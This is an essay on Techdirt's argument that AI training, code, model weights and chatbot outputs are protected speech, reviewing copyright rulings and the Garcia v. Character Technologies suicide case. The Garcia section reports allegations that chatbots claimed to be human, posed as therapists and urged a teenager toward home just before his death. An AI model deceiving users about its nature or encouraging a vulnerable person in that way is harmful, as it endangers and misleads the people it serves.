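# Techdirt's argument that AI outputs and code are protected speech under the First Amendment

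## Techdirt and the free-speech law it relies on

Techdirt is an American blog about technology, law and policy. Mike Masnick started it in 1997 and still edits it, and by its own count it has run more than 73,000 posts. Masnick coined the term "Streisand effect" for the way an attempt to suppress something online draws attention to it. His coverage of SOPA, an online-piracy bill that Congress shelved in 2012, made Techdirt the most linked-to media source in that debate, according to a Harvard study cited in Columbia World Projects' *Mike Masnick*. In 2015 he launched a think tank, the Copia Institute (Techdirt, *Announcing The Copia Institute*, 2015). Techdirt's *Hacking Policy Through Innovation, Not Lobbying* distinguished the institute from activist groups, trade groups and Washington lobbies. Masnick's company, Floor64, manages both the blog and the institute.

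Techdirt's argument about AI and free speech is spread across several documents. Masnick makes parts of it in his articles, usually while attacking a particular law. The Copia Institute makes other parts in comments to agencies and in amicus briefs (papers in which an outsider advises a court), which the California attorney Cathy Gellis writes, according to WPR's *Cathy Gellis*. Guest authors supply more. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote Techdirt's *Don’t Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, and his views are his own. Allies have published some of the fullest legal reasoning elsewhere. For example, *AI + 1A*, by Jung's colleague Corbin Barthold (2026), argues at length for protecting what chatbots write.

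The argument consists of three claims that apply to different kinds of government action. The first is that the First Amendment protects training, the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of existing material, because it protects reading. Techdirt's *Wherein The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office There’s No Place For...* recounts the Copia Institute's argument to the U.S. Copyright Office that people have a right to read, that this right covers the tools they read with, and that training software is one such tool. If this is correct, the First Amendment limits what copyright owners can forbid.

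Another claim is that software code is expression, so a rule against publishing code restricts speech. A federal appeals court agreed that code is expression in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Daniel Lyons, in AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, quotes the court's reasoning that code "will often convey information capable of comprehension and assessment by a human being". The people who had posted the code still lost, because the court found that the law targeted what the code did when it ran.

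The remaining claim is that outputs, meaning the text, images, audio or code that an AI system produces in response to a user, are speech. Jung argues in Techdirt that courts already treat all of these forms as speech. This claim matters most for bans on chatbots and for suits by people who say a chatbot harmed them. A court could accept it and still reject the claim about training, or the reverse.

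### The questions a court asks

The First Amendment says that Congress "shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech. Judges also apply it to state and local governments, but not to private companies, so a company that stops its own chatbot from discussing a topic doesn't violate anyone's First Amendment rights. Judges don't take "no law" literally. They assess a law by working through a series of questions, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) and Jung applies to chatbot bans.

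Courts first ask whether a law regulates speech or conduct. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Two lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. They therefore asked only whether it was rationally related to a legitimate aim, the easiest test for a government to pass. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. They reasoned that Chiles only spoke, and that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by relabeling it. They cited *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state charged Cohen with disturbing the peace, an offense that often involves conduct such as brawling, although he had only worn a jacket bearing an obscenity about the draft in a courthouse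 corridor.

Some laws regulate conduct and restrict a little speech incidentally. A ban on race discrimination in hiring also forbids a sign that reads "white applicants only", and the ban isn't generally thought to need special justification for that. In AI cases, whether the law is regulating speech at all is still contested. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, let most of the claims proceed and declined to rule on whether chatbot output is speech, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported.

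If the law does regulate speech, the court asks whether the speech belongs to an unprotected category. These categories include fraud, defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation), obscenity, "fighting words" likely to start a brawl, and a few others. The list is short and hard to expand. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to add videos of animal cruelty, and it later refused to add violent video games and false statements in general. A government that wants a new category has to show a long tradition of banning that kind of speech.

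Masnick relies on *Stevens* in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), which attacks Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" apps. A judge has declined more than once to block that ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Under the short list of unprotected categories, a legislature cannot deny chatbot text First Amendment protection because the technology is new and alarming. But defamation remains unprotected when a model produces it, so Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that the law may punish outputs whose content falls in an unprotected category.

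All other speech is protected, and the court then decides whether the law restricting it is content-based or content-neutral. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject, viewpoint or message, and content-neutral if it governs something else, such as when, where or how loudly people speak. This classification largely determines which test the government has to pass.

A town council might respond to complaints about loudspeakers in the park by banning amplified sound after ten at night. The rule would apply equally to a wedding band, a preacher and a candidate for mayor, and officials could enforce it without listening to the words, so a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. The town would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, does not restrict substantially more speech than that interest requires, and leaves people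 other good ways to communicate. The rule would probably survive, because sleep is an important interest and the candidate can still speak at noon.

Suppose instead that the council bans only amplified political speeches after ten. An officer would have to listen to the words to know whether anyone had broken the rule, so the rule is content-based and subject to strict scrutiny. The town must prove that it has a compelling interest and that it chose the least restrictive means of serving it. It would struggle to do so, because the wedding band is just as loud and a volume limit would give the neighbors the same quiet without singling out politics. A ban on speeches against the mayor would be worse because it would discriminate by viewpoint, which the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Chiles* that governments must nearly always abstain from doing.

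Few laws survive strict scrutiny, but the government has a real chance under intermediate scrutiny, so lawyers often fight hardest over which one applies. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check their visitors' ages, even though the law singles out those sites by their content. Jung's prediction that courts would strike down chatbot bans for minors depends on courts applying strict scrutiny, and a state defending such a ban would surely cite *Paxton*. I think that would be a stretch, because *Paxton* concerned material that minors have no right to see, and most of what a chatbot writes for a teenager is not that kind of material.

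The government can still regulate protected speech if it passes the test, and sometimes it does. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed that a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organizations regulated speech by its content, but upheld the ban. *Chiles* also repeats that courts apply a less strict test to laws that require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in their commercial speech.

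Masnick's own example is an older Minnesota law against spreading private sexual images of people without their consent. In 2020 the state's supreme court refused to create a new unprotected category for invasions of privacy, but it upheld the law under strict scrutiny. According to Masnick's Techdirt article, the law survived because it was narrowly drafted. It defined the images precisely and applied only to people who spread them intentionally and without consent, and who knew or should have known that the person shown expected privacy. Its seven exemptions protected journalists, scientists and patients seeking medical treatment, among others. Masnick objects that the drafters of the newer nudification ban ignored this model.

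### Speakers, listeners and machines

The argument for protecting a language model's output relies on the rights of the people and organizations that make or publish the text and of those who want to read it. The model is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but the argument does not require it to have any, just as freedom of the press does not depend on printing presses having rights.

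Readers have a First Amendment right to receive information, which Techdirt often calls the right to read. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Supreme Court sided with a Jehovah's Witness whom an Ohio town had arrested for handing out leaflets door to door. It held that the town could not substitute its own judgment for each householder's. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is probably the closest precedent for AI. A federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Court struck down the requirement because it limited his own rights, without needing to decide whether a publisher in China had any.

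In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court went further by protecting a man's possession of obscene films in his own home, although the state could still punish whoever sold them. A listener can therefore have a right to receive material even when the seller has no right to sell it.

Barthold bases his case for chatbots mainly on decisions like these, but he grants that *Stanley* relies on the privacy of the home and that humans wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*. The second concession is more important because none of the cases he lists involved text without a human author, so he is asking courts to extend them. He argues that a text affects its reader in the same way whatever its source, and that a reader who may weigh a foreign government's propaganda can weigh a machine's answer too.

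Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible objection from regulators, that readers are entitled only to what remains after the government has regulated the source. Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for stocking obscene books, even if they did not know what was in them. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, reasoning that booksellers would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold applies the same reasoning to rules that push AI companies to withhold answers.

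The argument from speakers' rights relies mostly on the principle that editing, meaning choosing and arranging material, is expression even when other people wrote the material. The Supreme Court has applied this principle to newspapers and parades, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority applied it to social media feeds. Barthold argues that an AI company makes comparable choices when it selects training data, sets objectives for the model and builds guardrails. The digital-rights group EFF counts users as speakers too, since outputs can reflect their expressive choices as well as the developer's. Unlike the reader's claim, the company's is weakened because its choices are general and nobody there picked or saw the particular sentences the model produces.

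### Why a damages award counts as government action

Much of the pressure on AI companies comes from private lawsuits. Tyler Tone's article for the free-speech group FIRE, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The First Amendment does not bind private parties, so it can seem irrelevant to these cases.

The Supreme Court dealt with that point in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement in the newspaper that contained factual errors. The Court rejected Alabama's argument that this was just one private party suing another. It held that the award was an exercise of state power because the state's law created the liability and the state's courts enforced it. Since *Sullivan*, officials who sue for libel have to prove that the publisher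 knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

The decision was meant to prevent self-censorship, since a publisher who fears ruinous damages will drop true and useful statements along with false ones. Tone argues that the danger is greater for AI, because a newspaper's editors can read every sentence before printing it, while a developer cannot review every output and might have to block whole subjects. A plaintiff could respond that a company's inability to check its product's answers is a reason to hold the company liable.

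Courts have generally sided with publishers in cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two foragers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms it identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a "product" under product-liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for defects without proof of fault. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

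People can still be held liable for what they say. Tone notes that courts have let claims proceed against a magazine whose "gun for hire" advertisement led to a murder, and in a case over a death linked to a detailed manual for hit men. A psychiatrist who advises a patient to self-harm can breach a duty of care that a stranger would not owe. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's ban because a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, whereas Colorado could punish a counselor merely for expressing a view.

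## Techdirt's case for AI training and computer code

In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked whether copyright owners should have to agree before anyone trains an AI system on their work, or should at least be able to object. In *Comment of the Copia Institute*, Gellis answered no to both on the institute's behalf. Later Techdirt posts about training and the First Amendment build on her short comment.

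### The right-to-read argument

Gellis starts by arguing that copyright gives the owner of a novel's copyright exclusive rights over making and performing it, but no right to decide who reads it afterwards. Someone who borrows the novel from a friend owes the novelist nothing. Gellis thinks copyright could hardly work otherwise, because the Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress, and keeping the public from the works that copyright encouraged people to write would defeat that purpose.

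She then adds the First Amendment right to receive information, citing *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), a dispute over a school board's removal of library books. *Pico* was a plurality opinion, so it doesn't bind later courts, and *Lamont*, the foreign-propaganda case, would have been a stronger citation. But few lawyers would dispute that people have a right to read.

Gellis also argues that the right to read would mean little if it didn't cover the tools people read with. Nobody can listen to a record without a record player, and many blind people read with screen readers, programs that turn text into speech. If the law let someone use a screen reader on one work but not on many, she argues, it would undermine the right to use it on even one. In her view, AI training is software reading on behalf of developers who could have read the same works themselves, so the developers don't need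 anyone's permission.

Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office Again* describes the institute's response, filed a little over a month later, to the objection that no human reads millions of books. The institute argued that reading a great deal very quickly is still reading. It said that the law doesn't penalize voracious readers, and that copyright gives nobody the power to forbid playing an LP at the wrong speed or watching a film on fast forward.

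Most defenders of AI companies make a more modest claim, that training is fair use. Courts judge fair use by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, does well on the first factor. Gellis says that training must be fair use at the very least, but she thinks relying on that defense concedes too much, because it accepts that using a tool to read could infringe a copyright in some other case.

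Masnick is less concerned about this. He writes in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* that reading a lawfully bought book shouldn't trigger copyright at all, but that fair use is a good outcome if the copies made during training force a court to consider it. The copyright statute also says that a fair use is "not an infringement", so the finding carries no legal stigma. Gellis's distinction matters more in practice, because the defendant usually has to prove fair use and courts decide it case by case, so a company that wins one suit can lose the next.

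### Where the analogy with reading breaks down

Training an AI model is closer to photocopying a library book than to reading it, because training involves making copies. Someone who photocopies the book needs a license or an exception, even if they only want to read it at home. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, the report that followed the 2023 inquiry, describes how developers gather raw text, filter out what they don't want, strip website clutter from the rest and compile the results into larger datasets. One such dataset, the Pile, drew on 22 smaller collections, including a set of full-length books called Books3. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their works, and the Office concluded that building a training dataset "clearly implicates" that right even if the developer soon deletes the data, according to Mondaq's *Copyright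 Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*.

Gellis's partial answer is that screen readers and web browsers also put temporary copies of text into a computer's memory. If every such copy counts, then all digital reading is copying that the law happens to tolerate, which is the result she warns about. But this answer works better for a copy that lasts only as long as the reading than for a dataset that a company stores and reuses. Masnick argues, more radically, that the statute excludes purely digital files because it defines a copy as a "material object", though he acknowledges that courts rejected this argument long ago.

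The model may also hold copies. OpenAI told the Office that a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, are just "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships. Music publishers replied with 500 examples in which a request for a song's lyrics had produced nearly identical text. The Office's report cites the legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who reconcile the two positions by noting that a model can learn patterns at any level of detail, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized text. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 model on the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and gave each later word more than 90%. AI companies describe memorization as rare and unintended. If they are right, memorization weakens the comparison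 with a human reader only for the works affected.

The larger obstacle for Gellis is that the Supreme Court has already said how copyright and the First Amendment fit together. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), publishers and others who relied on old works challenged a law that lengthened copyrights by twenty years. The Court held that copyright contains its own protections for speech, namely fair use and the distinction between ideas and expression, under which an author owns the wording of a book but not its facts and ideas. The Court said that courts need not apply any further First Amendment test as long as Congress leaves the "traditional contours" of copyright alone. It said the same in *Golan v. Holder* (2012), when it let Congress restore copyright to foreign works that Americans had been free to use.

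Under these decisions, Gellis could still make the narrow argument that a power to forbid reading would depart from copyright's traditional contours, so the First Amendment would apply in full. She comes close to this in her comment when she treats control over reading as something copyright never included. A court would probably answer that no part of copyright is more traditional than the reproduction right, and that the company is being sued for copying. Her argument would be stronger if Congress passed a new law requiring a license for any machine analysis of a text, however brief the copy.

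*Eldred* and *Golan* also bear on a complaint that the Copia Institute published on Techdirt in May 2025, when the Copyright Office released its report on AI training. The institute objected that the report contained "not a single mention of the First Amendment", although the institute had raised the subject in its comments. The post called the omission odd because fair use is one of the main ways copyright complies with the First Amendment. The Office could reply that it had no need to mention the First Amendment, because if fair use already protects speech, an agency that applies fair use correctly has done what the Constitution requires.

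The complaint has more force where fair use is uncertain. The Office accepted that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative", but it also gave weight to the harm AI-generated works might do to the market for human-made works. The institute argued that the evidence for such harm is often dubious, and that the Supreme Court made a similar mistake in its 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince. When two fair use factors favor opposite outcomes and the evidence on one is thin, it is reasonable to consider which outcome leaves people freer to speak.

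The same post credits the Office with acknowledging another of the institute's points, that bias and inaccuracy would distort a model trained only on licensed works. The institute's reply comment had used hiring software as an example, arguing that if a system discriminates because its data was too limited, limiting the data further will make it worse. This is plausible, but the amount of distortion would depend on what developers could license. A brief from the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, one of many in the OpenAI litigation described below, argues that training licenses are workable. Either way, the institute's point is mainly about policy. It can help a company show that the public benefits from unlicensed training, but it doesn't establish a constitutional right to train.

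### What the courts have decided

Three disputes have produced the main rulings on training since 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the originals. But he refused to excuse the permanent library of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded, adding that buying a copy later "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", as Fortune's *AI training is fair use* (2025) reported. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

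Alsup's reasoning about training resembles Gellis's. He wrote that the models trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", but he used the comparison to weigh a fair-use factor, not to place training outside copyright. His treatment of the pirated library also exposes a gap in her comment. The comment assumes that developers could lawfully have read the works but doesn't discuss where their copies come from, and a right to read a book doesn't include a right to steal it. Masnick called this part of the ruling "close to reasonable", but worried that it could endanger search engines and archives, which also store huge numbers of works without permission.

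Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but he worried that a model could flood the market with competing works, so that a lesser-known biography of Lyndon Johnson, for example, would lose its readers to machine-written ones. Meta won anyway because the authors who sued had presented no evidence of such an effect. Chhabria also rejected Alsup's analogy between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, saying that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. This is the most direct judicial answer to the Copia Institute's claim that volume and speed make no difference.

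In Techdirt's *Two Judges, Same District, Opposite Conclusions* (2025), Masnick attacked the ruling. He argues that "AI slop" is no substitute for a good biography, but this is a poor basis for a legal rule because it depends on the models staying bad. His better argument is that biographers have always read their rivals' books and then competed with them, and they don't infringe by taking facts and ideas without the protected wording. Books that copy no protected expression could cause the kind of market harm Chhabria described. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, goes further and calls the Copyright Office's version of this market-harm theory unconstitutional.

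The third dispute reached a federal appeals court. Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors place above each judicial opinion. In September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross's copying wasn't fair use because the company wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a highly similar purpose.

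Mills takes the decision to mean that training is never fair use where a market for licenses exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower, and the court noted that Ross's system was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. Rights-holders still see a threat to chatbot makers, as the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, shows. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the court over merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Merger is part of the line between ideas and expression that *Eldred* relied on, so if courts draw that line badly, copyright's built-in protection for speech is weaker than the Supreme Court assumed.

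None of these judgments rests on the First Amendment. The judges treated training as copying and asked whether fair use excused it, the approach Gellis wanted to avoid. Williams (2026) reported in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that the question remains unsettled nationally. The largest pending case combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others. The parties have asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to rule on fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 amicus briefs, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

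The US Justice Department has taken OpenAI's side on this question. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, explains that the department wants courts to judge training separately from any infringing text a model later produces. Masnick agreed with its legal analysis in Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), despite his low opinion of the department. He stresses the harm to competition, arguing that if developers must buy licenses, only the richest companies will be able to afford them, so a ruling meant to punish the big AI firms would entrench them and wipe out smaller rivals.

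### Code as speech

The Copia Institute has developed its claim about code much less than its claim about reading. Gellis spends one sentence of her comment on it, saying that developing and using software often implicates expression. Most of the legal support for the claim comes from two older cases.

In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The government classed encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and required him to get a license first. A federal trial judge held that his source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech. A divided appeals panel agreed in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another precisely. It found that the license requirement gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance. But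 the panel stressed that it wasn't calling all software expressive. Its opinion never became binding precedent, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then loosened its rules.

*Corley* did set a lasting precedent, but it gave code less protection. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on distributing such tools. The court counted the program as speech but reasoned that, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, code can take effect at the click of a mouse, without a person reading it and deciding to act. Because the ban targeted that function, the court treated the ban as content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

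The decision also poses a problem for the right-to-read argument. Corley's side argued that people who had bought DVDs needed a program like DeCSS to make fair use of them. The court answered that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work by the user's preferred technique. Gellis claims that a right to read includes a right to the tools for reading, which is broader than anything that court accepted. The issue is current again, since Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic under the same act in October 2026, alleging that it had circumvented technical protections.

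### Model weights

To share a model, a developer publishes its weights, a file that may hold billions of numbers. Programmers write the code that produces these numbers during training, but they don't write the numbers themselves, and nobody could read them as one reads a program. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, relies on this difference to argue that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. On that view, *Bernstein* doesn't support treating weights as speech, because they lack the expressive role that made Bernstein's code speech.

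The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) maintains that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, warned more cautiously that the government may need to tailor its rules on open models to the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, allow that a model's algorithms or outputs may have some protection. The question was still open in April 2026, when Trevino and Nikolich devoted a paper to it, *Securing the Weights* (2026).

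Rozenshtein seems right that "code is speech" is usually a poor fit for weights, though there are exceptions, such as when a researcher publishes a small model's weights so that colleagues can check a finding about how it works. But a file need not be readable to deserve protection. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though ink is not itself expressive. Weights could likewise be protected as something people need in order to speak and read. This argument is close to Gellis's about record players, and it is a more promising basis for protecting weights than the analogy with source code. Weights would still be subject to general laws, just as newspapers must obey fire safety rules.

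Some supporters of protection take a similar view of the older slogan. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants courts to recognize the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI as protected expression, but he urges his allies to get past "'code is speech' copium". He thinks the fact that the technology is a large *language* model should matter a good deal.

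DeCSS unlocked discs, which isn't speech, but running a language model's weights produces sentences. That difference complicates the use of *Corley* against weights. If a legislature restricts a model because the model can break into computer networks, it can argue with some justification that it is regulating a function, as Congress did with DeCSS. But if it restricts the same weights because of what the model might tell people, the function it objects to is producing text, and whether *Corley* helps the government depends on whether that text counts as speech.

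## The Garcia ruling and the dispute over chatbot output

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, faced that question in May 2025 in a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy. She was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so she had to take the complaint's allegations as true, and no jury ever tested them.

### The lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which was then rated for ages twelve and up, offers chatbots called Characters that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell mostly talked to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to the complaint, as Conway summarized it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), he grew withdrawn, quit basketball and wrote that he couldn't go a day without one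 of the Characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the Character that he would come home to her. The chatbot urged him to, and he died by suicide shortly afterward.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. Google had supplied the company with computing power and later paid to license its technology. Garcia objected to what the Characters said about sex and suicide, and to how the company had built the app. The app didn't check users' ages or give them a way to report problems, and its Characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people.

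The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. In a motion quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, Character Technologies pointed out that courts had consistently dismissed suits against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. Judges had indeed rejected claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books, violent video games and, in a 1979 Florida case, television violence to which a boy was allegedly addicted. The company compared its Characters to people talking on social media and to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). It argued that its users had a right to receive what the Characters wrote, and didn't claim to be the speaker.

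### Conway's order

Conway first had to decide whether Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, since litigants usually can't assert other people's. The Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer, and she thought the company was in much the same position. She called the users' right to receive the chatbots' speech "purported" because she hadn't yet decided whether the output was speech. A news report carried by MTSU, a Tennessee university with a website on the First Amendment, nevertheless took her decision on this point to mean that users have that right.

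The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She faulted the defendants for relying on analogies to protected media that they hadn't developed. Beyond noting the resemblance, she reasoned, they needed to explain how chatbots resemble those media. Video games, for example, earned protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, "are speech".

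Garcia wanted Conway to ask whether anyone intended to convey a message, as judges do with conduct such as flag burning. Conway agreed with the defendants that this test was designed for conduct, but she inferred from it that words must also be expressive to count as speech. She turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, the social media case, for help in deciding whether a chatbot's words are expressive.

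Barrett had joined the majority in treating a platform's choices about its feed as expression, but she wondered whether that would still hold if the platform delegated those choices. If people write an algorithm to delete posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their decision. An algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like might be different. Owners might also tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to determine what is hateful. Barrett asked whether any human being would then have chosen to exclude a particular view. Conway wrote, in a single sentence, that Character.AI's output looked more like this kind of delegation than like a human decision that software carries out.

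FIRE (2025) objected that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that weren't before the Court, and said only that the answer "might" be different. A more serious problem is that Barrett was asking whether a platform's owners were speaking, while Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to receive speech. The reader in *Lamont* won whether or not the publisher had any rights. Conway could have held that a listener's right still requires a human speaker somewhere. That is a respectable position, but she would have had to argue for it herself, because Barrett did not do so in her concurrence.

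The company's own strategy contributed to this. FIRE criticized Conway for ignoring the developer's expression, but acknowledged in a footnote that the defendants had raised only their users' rights. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman was unsure what First Amendment role the defendants had if they didn't claim to be publishers. The company probably avoided claiming the chatbot's words as its own speech because that would make them harder to disown when they do harm.

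Goldman also guessed that the defense lawyers would read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again once the evidence was in. That seems right, since Conway quoted another Florida judge who had declined to dismiss a case "in its infancy" when the law was unsettled. Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, though her order is often cited as holding that it does not.

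### The app and the ideas in it

Garcia's product-liability claims required a "product". Courts generally don't count ideas or words as products, which is partly why the mushroom foragers lost their suit against a publisher. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone struck by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver. Conway followed that approach, allowing Garcia to sue over defects in the Character.AI app but not over "ideas or expressions within the app".

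The distinction works well for age checks and reporting buttons, which a company could add without changing a word that any Character writes, but less well for human mannerisms. A Character's "Uhm" is a design choice, but it is also dialogue, like a stutter that a novelist writes for a character. FIRE quoted a federal judge in Illinois who had rejected a similar attempt to separate a video game's allegedly harmful features from its content. The judge compared it to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers and then denying that the order affected their books. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Applied broadly, that reasoning would eliminate her distinction, since nearly every harmful sentence reaches its reader through some feature of the app.

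She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest proceed against Character Technologies and Google. One surviving claim, for deceptive trade practices, concerned Characters that insisted they were human or posed as licensed therapists. It was probably the least vulnerable to a First Amendment defense, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

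### The failed appeal and the settlement

Defendants in federal court usually can't appeal a ruling like this until the case ends. But a judge can permit an earlier appeal on a debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Character Technologies asked Conway for permission, and FIRE supported the request, calling the issue one of "pure, abstract law" that might end the suit. Garcia's side answered that the question might be important or controversial but would do little to speed up the case, as Mealey's *Family* (2025) reported.

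Conway denied an immediate appeal in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the suit would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court couldn't review her ruling without analyzing the factual allegations. Her product ruling supports the first reason, because a claim about missing age checks doesn't depend on whether output is speech. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed in favor of an appeal, unintentionally gives some support to the second. Most of its argument is about how companies build chatbots and how people use them, which are factual matters that a court would normally want to examine through evidence.

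In September, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that Conway had "so far" rejected the company's First Amendment arguments (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI products. She also said she had never seen her son's final messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

The case has since reportedly settled, along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, according to *When Chatbots Talk*, a newsletter article by midwesterncitizen. So no appeals court ruled on Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it because a trial judge's decision doesn't bind them.

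### Techdirt's guest authors on the case

Much of Techdirt's coverage came from guest authors, especially Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron. Miers (2026) argues in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* that people confide in chatbots partly because chatbots aren't people, and she quotes users who credit the chatbots with saving their lives. Two months earlier, in March 2026, she published her main article on Sewell's death, *Human Problems*, with Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye and Michael Goodyear.

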